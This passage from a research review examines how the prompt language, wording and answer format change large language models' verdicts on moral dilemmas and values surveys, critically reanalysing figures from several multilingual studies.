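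Jin and colleagues' paraphrase test gives the best available comparison for the effect of wording, though it covered only two models and 14 languages. The models gave the same answer to at least four of five wordings in 75.9% of cases, compared with 37.5% expected from random guessing. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56. If the two possible answers were equally common, two wordings of the same dilemma would get different answers about 22% of the time.

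Even this probably understates the effect of rewording, because GPT-4's paraphrases changed only the opening sentence about the brake failure. A translation changes every word, including the words for the characters who might die.

The 22% measures changed answers, many of which may cancel out in a preference share, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the 15-to-25-point spread between languages. The spread of the six shares across paraphrases would be the right figure to compare with the spread between languages.

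Some wording effects are larger than that. The footbridge dilemma is a variant of the trolley problem in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a bridge. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on four versions of it. Answers in favour of pushing rose from 2% in the original version to 71% in one labelled "described" for o3-mini, and from 5% to 43% for o3. Both models often refused to answer the original version, which may partly explain the low starting figures. GPT-4o never favoured pushing in any version. If a translator used the equivalent of one wording in German and another in Korean, the results could show a large "language effect" in o3-mini and none in GPT-4o.

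Jin and colleagues checked their translations by asking online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much of the meaning survived in 44 languages. Of these, 39 averaged at least 3. The check was small, with only 169 responses, and some languages, such as Polish (2.26) and Danish (5.00), had a single rater. The ratings were also somewhat noisy, since English itself received only 4.53. Simplified Chinese received 4.63 and Spanish 4.49, so obviously bad translation is unlikely to explain the difference between Llama's scores in those two languages.

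A translation can preserve a sentence's meaning and still change the model's answer. The phrase "large man", for example, might be neutral in one language and insulting in another. Jin and colleagues compared the ratings with the number of speakers and found no relationship. It would be more informative to test whether the worst translations also produce the most unusual preferences.

Missing answers add further uncertainty. If a model refuses a share *r* of the dilemmas and picks one side in a share *s* of the rest, it could have picked that side in anywhere from *s*(1 − *r*) to *s*(1 − *r*) + *r* of the dilemmas had it answered them all. At GPT-3's refusal rate of 12.1%, that range is 12 points wide, nearly as large as the lower estimates of the spread between languages. GPT-3's clusters also list only 50 of the 107 entries, perhaps because the model gave too few usable answers in the others.

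In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 gave sensible reasons for its choices in most languages, but not always in Zulu, Maori and several Slavic languages. In Zulu, for example, it justified one choice with repeated sentences about how a doctor and a homeless person "should be tested". A change in preference in such a language may reflect poor comprehension rather than different values.

### A test without machine-translated dilemmas

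Vida and colleagues avoided machine translation. They generated 6,500 scenarios with the Moral Machine's own code and used the website's official translations in its ten languages. Native speakers translated the instructions. The models' preferences still differed by language, so machine translation cannot fully explain the differences. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for other kinds of moral judgment.

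Refusals don't explain all the differences between languages either. Most of the lost Arabic sessions came from Falcon 7B, MPT 7B and MPT 30B, whose answers looked random anyway. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost at most 2% of its sessions in any language, yet its preferences varied with the prompt language. It strongly preferred to save people who were crossing legally when prompted in Spanish, but had only a slight preference in the Western languages and none in the Eastern ones. This is better evidence for a language effect than most of the MultiTP figures, though Vida and colleagues did not run a paraphrase test, which would have made it stronger.

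None of the models reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters found in human responses. Spanish was always close to the Western languages, and Vida and colleagues suggest this may be because much of the Spanish training text comes from Spain.

Llama 3 70B came closer to human preferences in the Eastern languages, where the typical gap was 0.56, than in the Western ones, where it was 0.71. But its preferences were mostly the opposite of the human ones, and they were weaker in the Eastern languages. A weaker opposite preference is closer to the human figure, so the gap could be smaller in the Eastern languages even if the model had learned nothing about Eastern values.

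The biggest surprise comes from comparing the two studies. Both tested Llama 3 70B, and they found nearly opposite preferences.

| Tradeoff | Jin and colleagues: average share | Vida and colleagues: side the model favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 93.8% | pets |
| More lives over fewer | 83.2% | fewer lives |
| Women over men | 91.4% | men, slightly |
| Higher status over lower | 70.9% | lower status |
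| Young over elderly | 77.3% | no clear side overall |
| Fit over less fit | 69.0% | no clear side |

Language cannot explain this, because Vida and colleagues found the first two preferences and the one for lower status in all three groups of languages. The answer format may be the cause. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about whom to save, whereas Vida and colleagues had it choose between numbered scenarios that described who would die. If the model typed the number of the group it wanted to save, the analysis would count that group as killed and reverse the model's preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured humans over pets under the same instructions, so any such confusion did not affect every model. Neither study tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, test design changed Llama's apparent preferences far more than language did.

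### Tests on newer models

Most newer trolley tests have not varied the language on its own. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes reasoning models and up to 10,000 scenarios per model, but it varies only nine Moral Machine attributes, not the language.

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reused MultiTP for 20 countries and seven open-weight models, with each dilemma in the country's own language. They read the scores each model assigned to answers A and B before it wrote anything, which removed refusals from the measurement. They also combined the scores from both option orders to cancel any general bias towards one letter.

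To move models closer to each country's human preferences, the study gave a model four descriptions of typical residents, based on survey data, and combined the resulting scores. This reduced misalignment by 10% to 24% in six models and by 3% in the smallest. The dilemmas were already in the local language, so the improvement shows that the prompt language had not been enough to bring out local preferences. A paragraph describing the country's values barely helped. The study has no English version of the same questions, so it cannot show what the local language contributed.

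Prompt language can greatly change the tradeoffs models make outside moral dilemmas. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money models would accept for an inconvenience. Switching from English to another language raised the amount in nearly every case, sometimes a hundredfold. Mixtral accepted between €1 and €10 in English but refused anything below €1,000 in Dutch and Chinese. Differences in the cost of living don't explain the pattern. These results suggest that moral dilemmas with a forced choice between two fixed options could miss large changes in how much one option must offer before a model chooses it.

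Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, replaced the car crash with a robot that must decide whom to help first, for example three dementia patients or one, a child or a grandparent, or a celebrity or an ordinary traveller. They put nine such scenarios to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They used four prompt styles and ran each prompt 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

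Their benchmark is the order of the countries rather than the exact shares. In the human data, for example, Americans prefer saving the larger group much more strongly than Japanese people do, although both lean the same way. A model passes if its preferences are stronger in the countries where the human ones are. Moderate or random answers don't help a model on this test, although they do help its misalignment score.

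The models mostly failed to match the human pattern. Some always helped the larger group in every language, so their answers showed no differences between languages. Ng and Kasneci also report that the models matched the human pattern nearly twice as well in Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. The other study used different models, dilemmas and measures, which may explain why Llama 3.1 70B scored excellently in Chinese there. Asking the models to reason before answering sometimes made the match worse, while giving them examples that contrasted one culture with another improved it most consistently.

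Ng and Kasneci changed the language, country and setting together because a robot in Japan would normally face all three at once. This makes the test realistic, but the test cannot separate the effect of the Japanese language from the effect of being told about Japan. Separating them would require also asking about the Japanese setting in English, which they leave to later work.

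## Verdicts on the same dilemma in two or more languages, and what causes the difference

Two other research groups came closer than Ng and Kasneci to isolating the effect of language. Both had models judge whether someone in an everyday conflict had acted acceptably, instead of choosing whose life to save. One group compared models' verdicts in six languages with human judgments. The other separated the language a model reads from the language it reasons in.

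### Six languages scored against human judgments

For *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used four datasets:

- MoralExceptQA, 148 English scenarios about when breaking a rule is acceptable;
- ETHICS, a large English collection with separate parts on common sense, duty, justice, utilitarianism and virtue;
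- CMoralEval, a Chinese collection, from which they took 6,072 items per language;
- UniMoral, with 194 items per language and judgments from speakers of each one.

A translation program converted the first three datasets into the other languages. UniMoral, which Kumar and Jurgens introduced in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), needs no translation. It combines dilemmas from psychology with real cases from social media.

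The measure of accuracy is weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision *P* (how often the answer is correct when the model gives it) with recall *R* (how many of the cases where it is correct the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the two answers, weighting each by how often that answer is the correct one. A model that guesses at random, choosing each answer half the time, scores 0.50 if both answers are correct equally often and slightly more if they are not.

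The table shows the UniMoral scores, with the languages ordered from the highest average to the lowest.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
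| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

English has the highest average score by a wide margin, but results vary greatly between models. Llama 3.3 70B did about equally well in all six languages, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst in Spanish. Current models therefore don't necessarily score low in Hindi or Arabic.

English also led on MoralExceptQA and all five parts of ETHICS, which is less surprising because the scenarios and the "correct" answers come from English speakers. On the Chinese dataset, Farid and colleagues report that Russian came first with 0.51, followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish, although by the same reasoning we would expect Chinese to lead.

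Russian's lead is too small to mean much. The 13 models' published scores average 0.52 in English and 0.51 in Russian, but the medians are 0.48 and 0.50, so which language scores higher depends on the type of average. Both languages' scores are also close to chance. The average model showed little knowledge of Chinese moral judgments in any language, so changing the language did not reveal hidden knowledge of them.

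### Different values or weaker comprehension?

A model could score badly in Hindi because it weighs moral considerations differently from Hindi speakers, or because it misunderstands the text. *One Model, Many Morals* contains an example that looks more like misunderstanding. Someone who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because she is taking a break after overworking herself. The model classified this explanation as reasonable in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it classified the explanation as unreasonable, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless. That argument supports the decision to stop, so the verdict contradicts the model's reasoning, and nothing in the answer suggests a different view of fairness.

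In Russian, the model gave the expected verdict but treated the break as a possible sign that the trainer was inefficient, so a correct verdict can also hide a misreading. In Hindi, the model gave no verdict that the scoring program could read.

On the native Hindi items, 11 of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less. Misunderstanding alone cannot explain scores this low, because a model that understood nothing and guessed would score about 0.50. A model can score this low if it gives the same answer almost every time, confuses the two answer codes, or produces many unreadable answers that count as errors. If the two correct answers are equally common, a model that always gives the same one scores 0.33.

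The answer format also seems to affect the results on translated items. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.87 on the justice questions and 0.11 on the duty questions in Arabic, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.93 and 0.13 in Hindi. If the models could not read these languages, they would have failed both sets. For a difference in values to explain the scores, a model would have to disagree with almost every judgment about duty while agreeing with almost every judgment about justice. Each of the 48 combinations of dataset and language had its own prompt template, so a problem with a template or its answer codes is a more likely cause.

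Comparing smaller and larger models doesn't show what causes the difference either. On native Arabic items, the score rose from 0.35 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.90 in the largest, which is consistent with better comprehension. But the Hindi score was 0.34 in both models, and in the Gemma 4 family the Arabic score fell from 0.67 in the smallest model to 0.13 in the largest.

Farid and colleagues say the native scenarios and judgments were collected independently in each language, so the English items may be easier, or the English-speaking annotators may have agreed more with one another. With 194 items, a model's accuracy also has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. That could explain the gap between Spanish and Chinese, but it is far too small to explain the one between English and Hindi.

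Low agreement with native speakers is therefore poor evidence that a model has different values in their language. A better test would also ask factual questions about each scenario, such as who did what and why. If a model answered those correctly in Hindi and still disagreed with Hindi speakers about the moral question, that would be much stronger evidence of different values.

A separate analysis counts how often a model's verdict on the same item differs between two languages, regardless of the human judgments. On the English datasets, English and Spanish verdicts differed 18% of the time, and English and Chinese verdicts 21%. Jin and colleagues' paraphrases within a single language produced a similar rate, about 22%. The comparison is rough because the models and dilemmas were different, but it suggests that changes in wording could account for many of the differences in verdicts between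 these languages.

### Similar reasons for different verdicts

Farid and colleagues found that a model's explanations stayed mostly the same across languages. If the model adopted local values in each language, its explanations should change along with its verdicts. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to rate how much each explanation from Qwen3.5 27B, the model with the best overall scores, drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on well-being, was the leading theory in five languages, while duty-based ethics led in Hindi. The explanations also went through similar stages in every language, such as identifying the problem and applying an ethical principle.

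An expert rated 40 explanations in English and Hindi and largely agreed with Llama's ratings, so Llama's ratings are probably usable. The prompts are a bigger concern, because many of them told the model which kind of ethics to apply. For instance, the Hindi template for the utilitarian questions opens by calling the model an expert in utilitarian ethics. Some of the similarity between languages may come from giving the model similar instructions in each. The result also describes only one of the 13 models.

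The researchers then looked for moral concerns that predicted the verdicts of all 13 models. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which groups such concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. In the translated datasets, they measured how strongly the words in each scenario signalled each concern. Scenarios with more Care words were more likely to receive a "permissible" verdict in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but not in Hindi or Spanish.

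On the native items, Care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language, but this doesn't show that the effect of Care disappears without translation. The native analysis used people's answers to a questionnaire about their own values, while the translated analysis used the words in the scenario. The native analysis also had at most 2,522 decisions per language (13 models and 194 items), compared with an average of about 44,000 in the translated analysis. Other things being equal, its margins of error would be about four times as wide, so the analysis could easily miss a modest effect of Care.

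The few significant results on native items still form no clear pattern. Fairness was negatively associated with the models' choices in English and positively associated with them in Spanish. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the moral concerns predicted the choices. These results give little support to the idea that switching language makes a model adopt a coherent set of local values, which can be tested more directly with surveys.

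### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

The prompts in *One Model, Many Morals* made each model read and reason in the same language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separately varied the input language, in which the dilemma is written, and the reasoning language, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

Their opening example concerns a pregnant woman, a recovering addict whose boyfriend has been dating her for only six months. His wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. The same model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. Testing only those two versions leaves the cause open, because both languages changed at once. The full design adds the two mixed versions:

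| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma in English** | condemns the parents | sides with the parents |
| **Dilemma in Chinese** | condemns the parents | sides with the parents |

Here the verdict follows the reasoning language. If it followed the input language, the two rows would differ and the two columns would match.

Li and colleagues applied this design to 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval and 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5, completed all four versions. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

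The main measure is the percentage of stories in which a model judged that the author had acted wrongly, or the condemnation rate. These are the rates for four of the models on the Reddit posts:

| Model | English dilemma, English reasoning | English dilemma, Chinese reasoning | Chinese dilemma, English reasoning | Chinese dilemma, Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 54.9% | 33.7% | 57.4% | 30.9% |
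| Qwen3 | 37.1% | 34.6% | 38.8% | 24.1% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 53.6% | 48.4% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 44.8% |

The paper calculates the effect of the reasoning language by holding the dilemma's language fixed in each row of the design and averaging the sizes of the two rows' changes. For Ernie, the changes are 21.2 and 26.5 points, an average of 23.9. The effect of the dilemma's language, calculated with the reasoning language held fixed, averages only 2.7 points for Ernie.

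On the Reddit posts, Li and colleagues report average effects across the nine models of 7.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the input language. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages are 6.9 and 3.3. They conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the input language.

The reported Reddit figures do not follow from the formula, however, which gives 11.3 and 7.2 points when applied to the published condemnation rates. They are close to the 7.0 and 3.5 points obtained by first letting opposite changes within a model cancel out. For example, switching Grok's reasoning to Chinese raised its condemnation rate by 19.2 points on English dilemmas and lowered it by 19.6 on Chinese ones. The formula counts this as an effect of about 19 points, but the effect almost disappears if the two changes cancel out.

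Grok, GLM 4.6 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, condemned the Reddit authors more often when the two languages differed than when they matched. The mismatch itself may have affected these models' verdicts, so their results don't separate cleanly into a reading effect and a reasoning effect.

The reasoning language still has the larger average effect under either calculation, but the size of its lead on the Reddit posts depends heavily on Ernie. Without Ernie, the formula gives 9.7 points for the reasoning language and 7.7 for the input language. The Chinese dilemmas are stronger evidence that the reasoning language has the larger effect. For them, the formula gives 6.2 points for the reasoning language and 2.0 for the input language, and eight of the nine models condemned authors less often when told to reason in Chinese, whichever language the dilemma was in.

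### Average shifts and individual flips

The flip rates give a different result from the condemnation rates, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. The input language changed at least as many verdicts as the reasoning language did. On the Reddit posts, changing only the input language flipped an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing only the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the rates were 16.1% and 13.1%.

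Changing the reasoning language moved the average verdict more than changing the input language because more of its flips went in the same direction. When the instruction changed from reasoning in English to reasoning in Chinese, 68% of the flips on the Reddit posts went from condemning the author to excusing them. Flips from a change of input language were more evenly balanced. The reasoning language therefore matters most for auditing a model's general leniency, but the input language matters just as much to a user who wants a consistent answer to one problem.

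Li and colleagues ran each version once at temperature zero and did not compare it with a reworded version in the same language, so neither flip rate has a proper baseline. Rates of 13% to 18% are lower than those Jin and colleagues got from paraphrasing, so ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain many of these flips. That sensitivity would less easily explain a shift in one direction. If 18% of 847 verdicts flipped at random, the condemnation rate would usually change by less than three points. Ernie's shift is far larger, but Claude's shifts are mostly within that range.

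The paper's flip rate for Grok also needs checking. It reports that 12.0% of Grok's verdicts on the Reddit posts flipped when the reasoning language changed, but Grok's condemnation rate on English dilemmas rose by 19.2 points. A condemnation rate cannot change by more than the share of verdicts that flip. Differences in which answers counted as valid might explain part of the discrepancy.

Both kinds of change often flipped the verdicts on the same stories. Li and colleagues estimate that, among stories whose verdict differed between the all-English and all-Chinese versions, either change alone would have flipped the verdict for about half of those in the Reddit set and 41% of those in the Chinese set. The estimate is indirect, but it fits the earlier finding that verdicts on close dilemmas are the most sensitive to any change.

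Li and colleagues use the flip rates to sort the nine models into four classes. The classes depend on whether a model's highest flip rate between the all-English and all-Chinese versions is above or below the group's median of 21%, and on whether the balance between the two kinds of flip stays similar across the two datasets.

| Class | Flip rate | Balance across datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
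| Coherent | lower | similar | DeepSeek R1 |
| Context-sensitive | lower | changes | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, GLM 4.6 |
| Unstable | higher | similar | Ernie 4.5, Qwen3, Nemotron Nano, Magistral Medium |
| Volatile | higher | changes | GPT-OSS |

The labels sound more definite than the evidence allows. A median cut-off puts about half of any group in the "higher" category, however stable the models are. GPT-OSS is the median model at 21.0%, so a tiny change would move it from "volatile" to "context-sensitive". Li and colleagues call the thresholds illustrative and advise users to set their own. The flip rates are more useful to an auditor than the labels.

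### Does the instruction create a persona?

To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told each model, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." This assigns the model an identity as well as a language, so the verdicts might reflect how the model portrays a Chinese person, and the language of the reasoning might make little difference. This is plausible because Kumar and Jurgens report in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* that descriptions of a persona or of moral values greatly improved models' performance on their dataset.

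Li and colleagues reply that changing the language of the dilemma still flips many verdicts when the instruction stays the same. This shows that the input language matters, but not why the reasoning instruction has an effect.

Their other reply is a small experiment with three models and 30 stories. In place of the native-speaker instruction, they told the models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. The share of verdicts that flipped relative to the standard English prompt fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. Most of the flips remained, which counts against a pure persona effect. But the reductions amount to about four stories for Ernie and one each for the other two. They also didn't measure how many verdicts would flip if they only reworded the English prompt.

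The objection is stronger because Ernie often didn't follow the instruction. When told to reason in English about a dilemma in Chinese, it did so 37% of the time on the Reddit posts and 0% of the time on the Chinese dilemmas. Yet on those Chinese dilemmas, it condemned 43.6% of authors under the English instruction and 31.5% under the Chinese one. If it never reasoned in English, switching to the English instruction raised its condemnation rate by 12 points without changing the reasoning language. The short explanation that accompanies each verdict may still have switched to English, so the instruction's wording is not the only possible cause.

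In the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the average effect was 5.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the input language. In the three that complied less often, the effects were 10.7 and 3.1. The reasoning language had the larger effect in both groups, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that poor compliance did not create the finding. However, if the language of the reasoning caused the shift, models that often ignored the instruction should have shifted less, but their average shift was about twice as large.

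The figures for the six compliant models are therefore a better guide than the headline ratio of two to one, but they still combine the effects of persona and language. Researchers could separate these effects by asking a model to reason in Chinese without mentioning a native speaker, and by asking a model in the role of a native Chinese speaker to reason in English.

### What could cause the difference

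Training data are the most obvious candidate for a cause, because a model learns different associations from the texts in each language. Farid and colleagues examined this by searching the public training data of OLMo 2 32B, a mainly English model, for phrases that also appeared in its answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers came from exact matches, and correct answers had no more overlap than incorrect ones, so the model was not simply repeating memorised moral judgments.

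The matching documents were usually in the same language as the answer, but several of the most frequent matches were not local sources of moral thought. For Chinese answers, these included sites that sell help with university essays. For Arabic and Hindi answers, most of the ten most frequent web pages were in English. A shared phrase doesn't prove that a document influenced a verdict, but the results show that learning from text in a language is different from learning the moral views of its speakers.

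The language of a story can also change where a model assumes it takes place. In one Reddit post, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying in her home, to stop showering together. One model criticised her in English. In Chinese it sided with her, partly because shared bathing "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture", although the original post doesn't mention a Chinese family. The translations may have encouraged such assumptions. The translating model was told to adapt the Reddit posts culturally where appropriate, and it replaced YouTube with the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu in one story and a text message with a WeChat message.

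Translation choices do not seem to explain why the reasoning language has a larger effect than the input language. When Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit test with Google Translate on eight models, the average effect was 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the input language. But the two effects differed little in five of the eight models, and Ernie again had by far the largest gap. The general shift towards leniency in Chinese was smaller, at 2.6 points instead of 5.6, although that difference could be due to chance.

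Shorter reasoning is another possible cause. The models' Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have considered fewer points. Shorter reasoning could also affect the verdicts through the answer format, where "Y" meant condemning the author and "N" meant excusing them. Huang found that some models are biased towards answering "no", and that this bias weakens when they reason. If shorter reasoning weakens it less, a model would appear more lenient in Chinese even if its moral priorities were the same in both languages. Swapping the meanings of the two letters would test this.

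Models' moral priorities seem fairly stable across languages. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly different moral concerns predicted each model's verdicts, and the order of those concerns changed little between language versions (average rank correlation 0.88). Each model's overall tendency to condemn changed more. Li and colleagues see this as a change in strictness rather than values, which would make it easier to correct. Their three detailed case studies seem to show deeper changes, but they chose those cases because the verdict and the moral concerns had changed sharply.

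Another possible explanation is preference training, in which developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the preferred kind. If most of those judgments concern English answers, the training might shape a model's strictness more thoroughly in English than in Chinese. Neither study tests this hypothesis, which would require comparing two copies of a model that differ only in the languages used for preference training.

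The cause may also lie in how a model produces its output. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Li and colleagues cite research by Wang, Adel and colleagues on a switch between languages in the late layers when models answer factual questions. If a model works out most of its answer in a form shared across languages, converting it into Chinese or English near the end could still change the verdict.

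With the dilemma's language fixed, 19.3% of Reddit verdicts flipped between English and Chinese reasoning. In the quarter of cases where the English and Chinese reasoning were most similar in meaning, 14.5% still flipped. The rate fell to 2.9% when the final explanations were also very similar, but that drop is almost unavoidable, because an explanation normally supports the verdict it accompanies. Flips despite similar reasoning could come from a late change of language or from ordinary instability in close cases. The experiment observed only the models' written output, so it cannot distinguish between these two causes.

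People often make more utilitarian choices when they consider a dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one. Costa, Foucart and colleagues described this pattern, now called the foreign-language effect, in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014). Li and colleagues suggest a parallel with the models' greater leniency in Chinese, but note that models are not bilingual speakers.

The parallel is weak for two reasons. Accepting harm to one person to save several differs from excusing someone's behaviour in a family argument. It is also unclear which language would be foreign to a model. If Chinese is the native language of models from Chinese developers, they should become more lenient in English, but Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek condemned authors less often when told to reason in Chinese. If English is native to all of them because it dominates their training data, their leniency in Chinese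 fits better, but the explanations in *One Model, Many Morals* do not fit. Hindi, the language with the lowest scores on native items, was the only one in which Qwen's explanations relied more on duty than on utilitarian reasoning.

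## Survey questions, ratings and advice in several languages

Researchers have also given language models questions from opinion surveys, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable, and have asked them for advice in several languages. Most of this work records attitudes rather than tradeoffs. If a model rates both religion and free speech at 80 out of 100, the ratings don't show which one it would favour if the two conflicted. A change in its ratings between languages therefore doesn't show how its forced choices would change.

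The surveys offer a better human comparison than the Moral Machine does. Interviewers have put the same questions to people in dozens of languages, so researchers can compare a model's Arabic answers with those of Arabic speakers. They can then test the most favourable explanation for language effects, that models adapt to the values of each language's speakers. Several of the studies also use models released in 2026.

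### Thirteen questions in the languages of the surveys

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o Mini 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Each question names an action, such as taking a bribe or having an abortion, and asks how justifiable it is on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the surveys' own translations, asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the answers. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the averages by each language's share of interviews, so Kenya's figure is 86% English and 14% Swahili.

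The answers varied considerably between languages, but the languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. The model's answers matched human answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. This isn't evidence that the model adapts to English or French speakers, because a model with one fixed set of Western attitudes would also match Western countries best.

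The method itself removes some national diversity. Interviews in Egypt and Lebanon were both held in Arabic, so the model gives identical answers for the two countries however much their populations disagree. Shared languages cannot explain the main finding, that Western and non-Western countries are closer together in the model's answers than in their populations' answers, because most such pairs of countries don't share a language.

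The direction of the differences is unclear because the paper uses negative values both where it describes the model as more accepting than people and where it describes it as more restrictive. Its appendix subtracts the model's answer from the human one, so a negative value means that the model is more accepting. The text follows this rule for the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, which the model judged more acceptable than people outside the West do. For homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the text also reports mostly negative values outside the West, but it describes the model as more restrictive.

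The second interpretation is almost certainly a mistake. Vicario and colleagues also write that the model's answers on these subjects cluster around Western levels in all languages, and that Western populations are more accepting. Its answers would then be more accepting than local opinion elsewhere. For bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and benefit fraud, the reported values seem to have the wrong sign. They are negative, but the model condemned these actions almost completely in every language. That makes it stricter than most populations, so the values should be positive.

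The answers about political violence fit the adaptation explanation worst. People in nearly all countries reject it, so a model that adapted to them would give similarly low answers in every language. Instead, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did, and many fell near the middle of the scale. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets the term. This could happen if the translated term suggests a violent protest in one language and an assassination in another, although a single question is weak evidence.

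### Ratings from newer models

An April 2026 forum post, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, describes a small test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version. The author asked each model, in four languages including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, to score a set of topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society". Each score is the average of 20 samples.

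Across models, Arabic prompts generally lowered scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised scores for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less between languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores.

Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, gave almost every topic between 60 and 70 points, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. Dropping the refusals would have made Sonnet look very consistent across languages. Twenty samples of the same prompt can't show whether Hindi itself or something in that particular translation caused the refusals.

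The scores of the two larger models varied more between languages, with an average standard deviation of 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller models. This difference between models was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), so it may be due to chance. The test only compared how much the models varied, not whether language affected the scores. The post also doesn't compare the language differences with the effect of rewording a prompt within one language.

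Earlier research had found more consistency. According to the literature review in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Moore and colleagues (2024) found that the larger models of the time were "relatively consistent" across paraphrases and translations, but less so on controversial topics. The forum test largely fits this pattern, since its results varied more on abortion and homosexuality than on democracy and free speech.

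### Do the answers move towards the speakers' values?

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether switching from English to another language brings models' answers closer to those of that language's speakers. This should happen if models adapt to the speakers, but if the changes are errors, they should have no particular tendency in that direction. The test used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, seven languages and 13 combinations of language and country.

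They measured the distance between a model's answer and the human answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions with ordered options, the distance depends on how far apart the answers are on the response scale. They then calculated how much closer the model came:

approach = distance of the English answer − distance of the answer in the other language

The approach is positive if the model moved towards the speakers and negative if it moved away. It cannot exceed the shift, which is the distance between the model's two answers.

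| Model | Shift when only the language changes | Approach when only the language changes | Approach when asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | +0.034 |

The models' answers changed, but hardly any of the change brought them closer to the speakers' answers. Only Gemini's moved closer, by less than a tenth of their total shift, and Qwen's moved noticeably further away.

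The last column makes ignorance a less likely explanation. Those prompts were also in the local language, but they asked how someone from the country would answer. All four models came closer to the human answers, so they had some relevant knowledge that changing the language alone did not bring out. They did best on religion and worst on subjects such as trust in institutions. But the models were predicting other people's answers instead of giving their own, so the improvement doesn't show that they would apply local values when giving advice.

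The approach score understates adaptation on divisive questions because it compares a single answer from the model with the answers of a whole population. Suppose 62% of a country's people say yes to a question and 38% say no. A model that switches from no to yes reduces its distance from 0.62 to 0.38, an approach of only 0.24 for a shift of 1. In an evenly divided country, the approach would be zero whichever answer the model gave. The score still detected the improvement in the last column.

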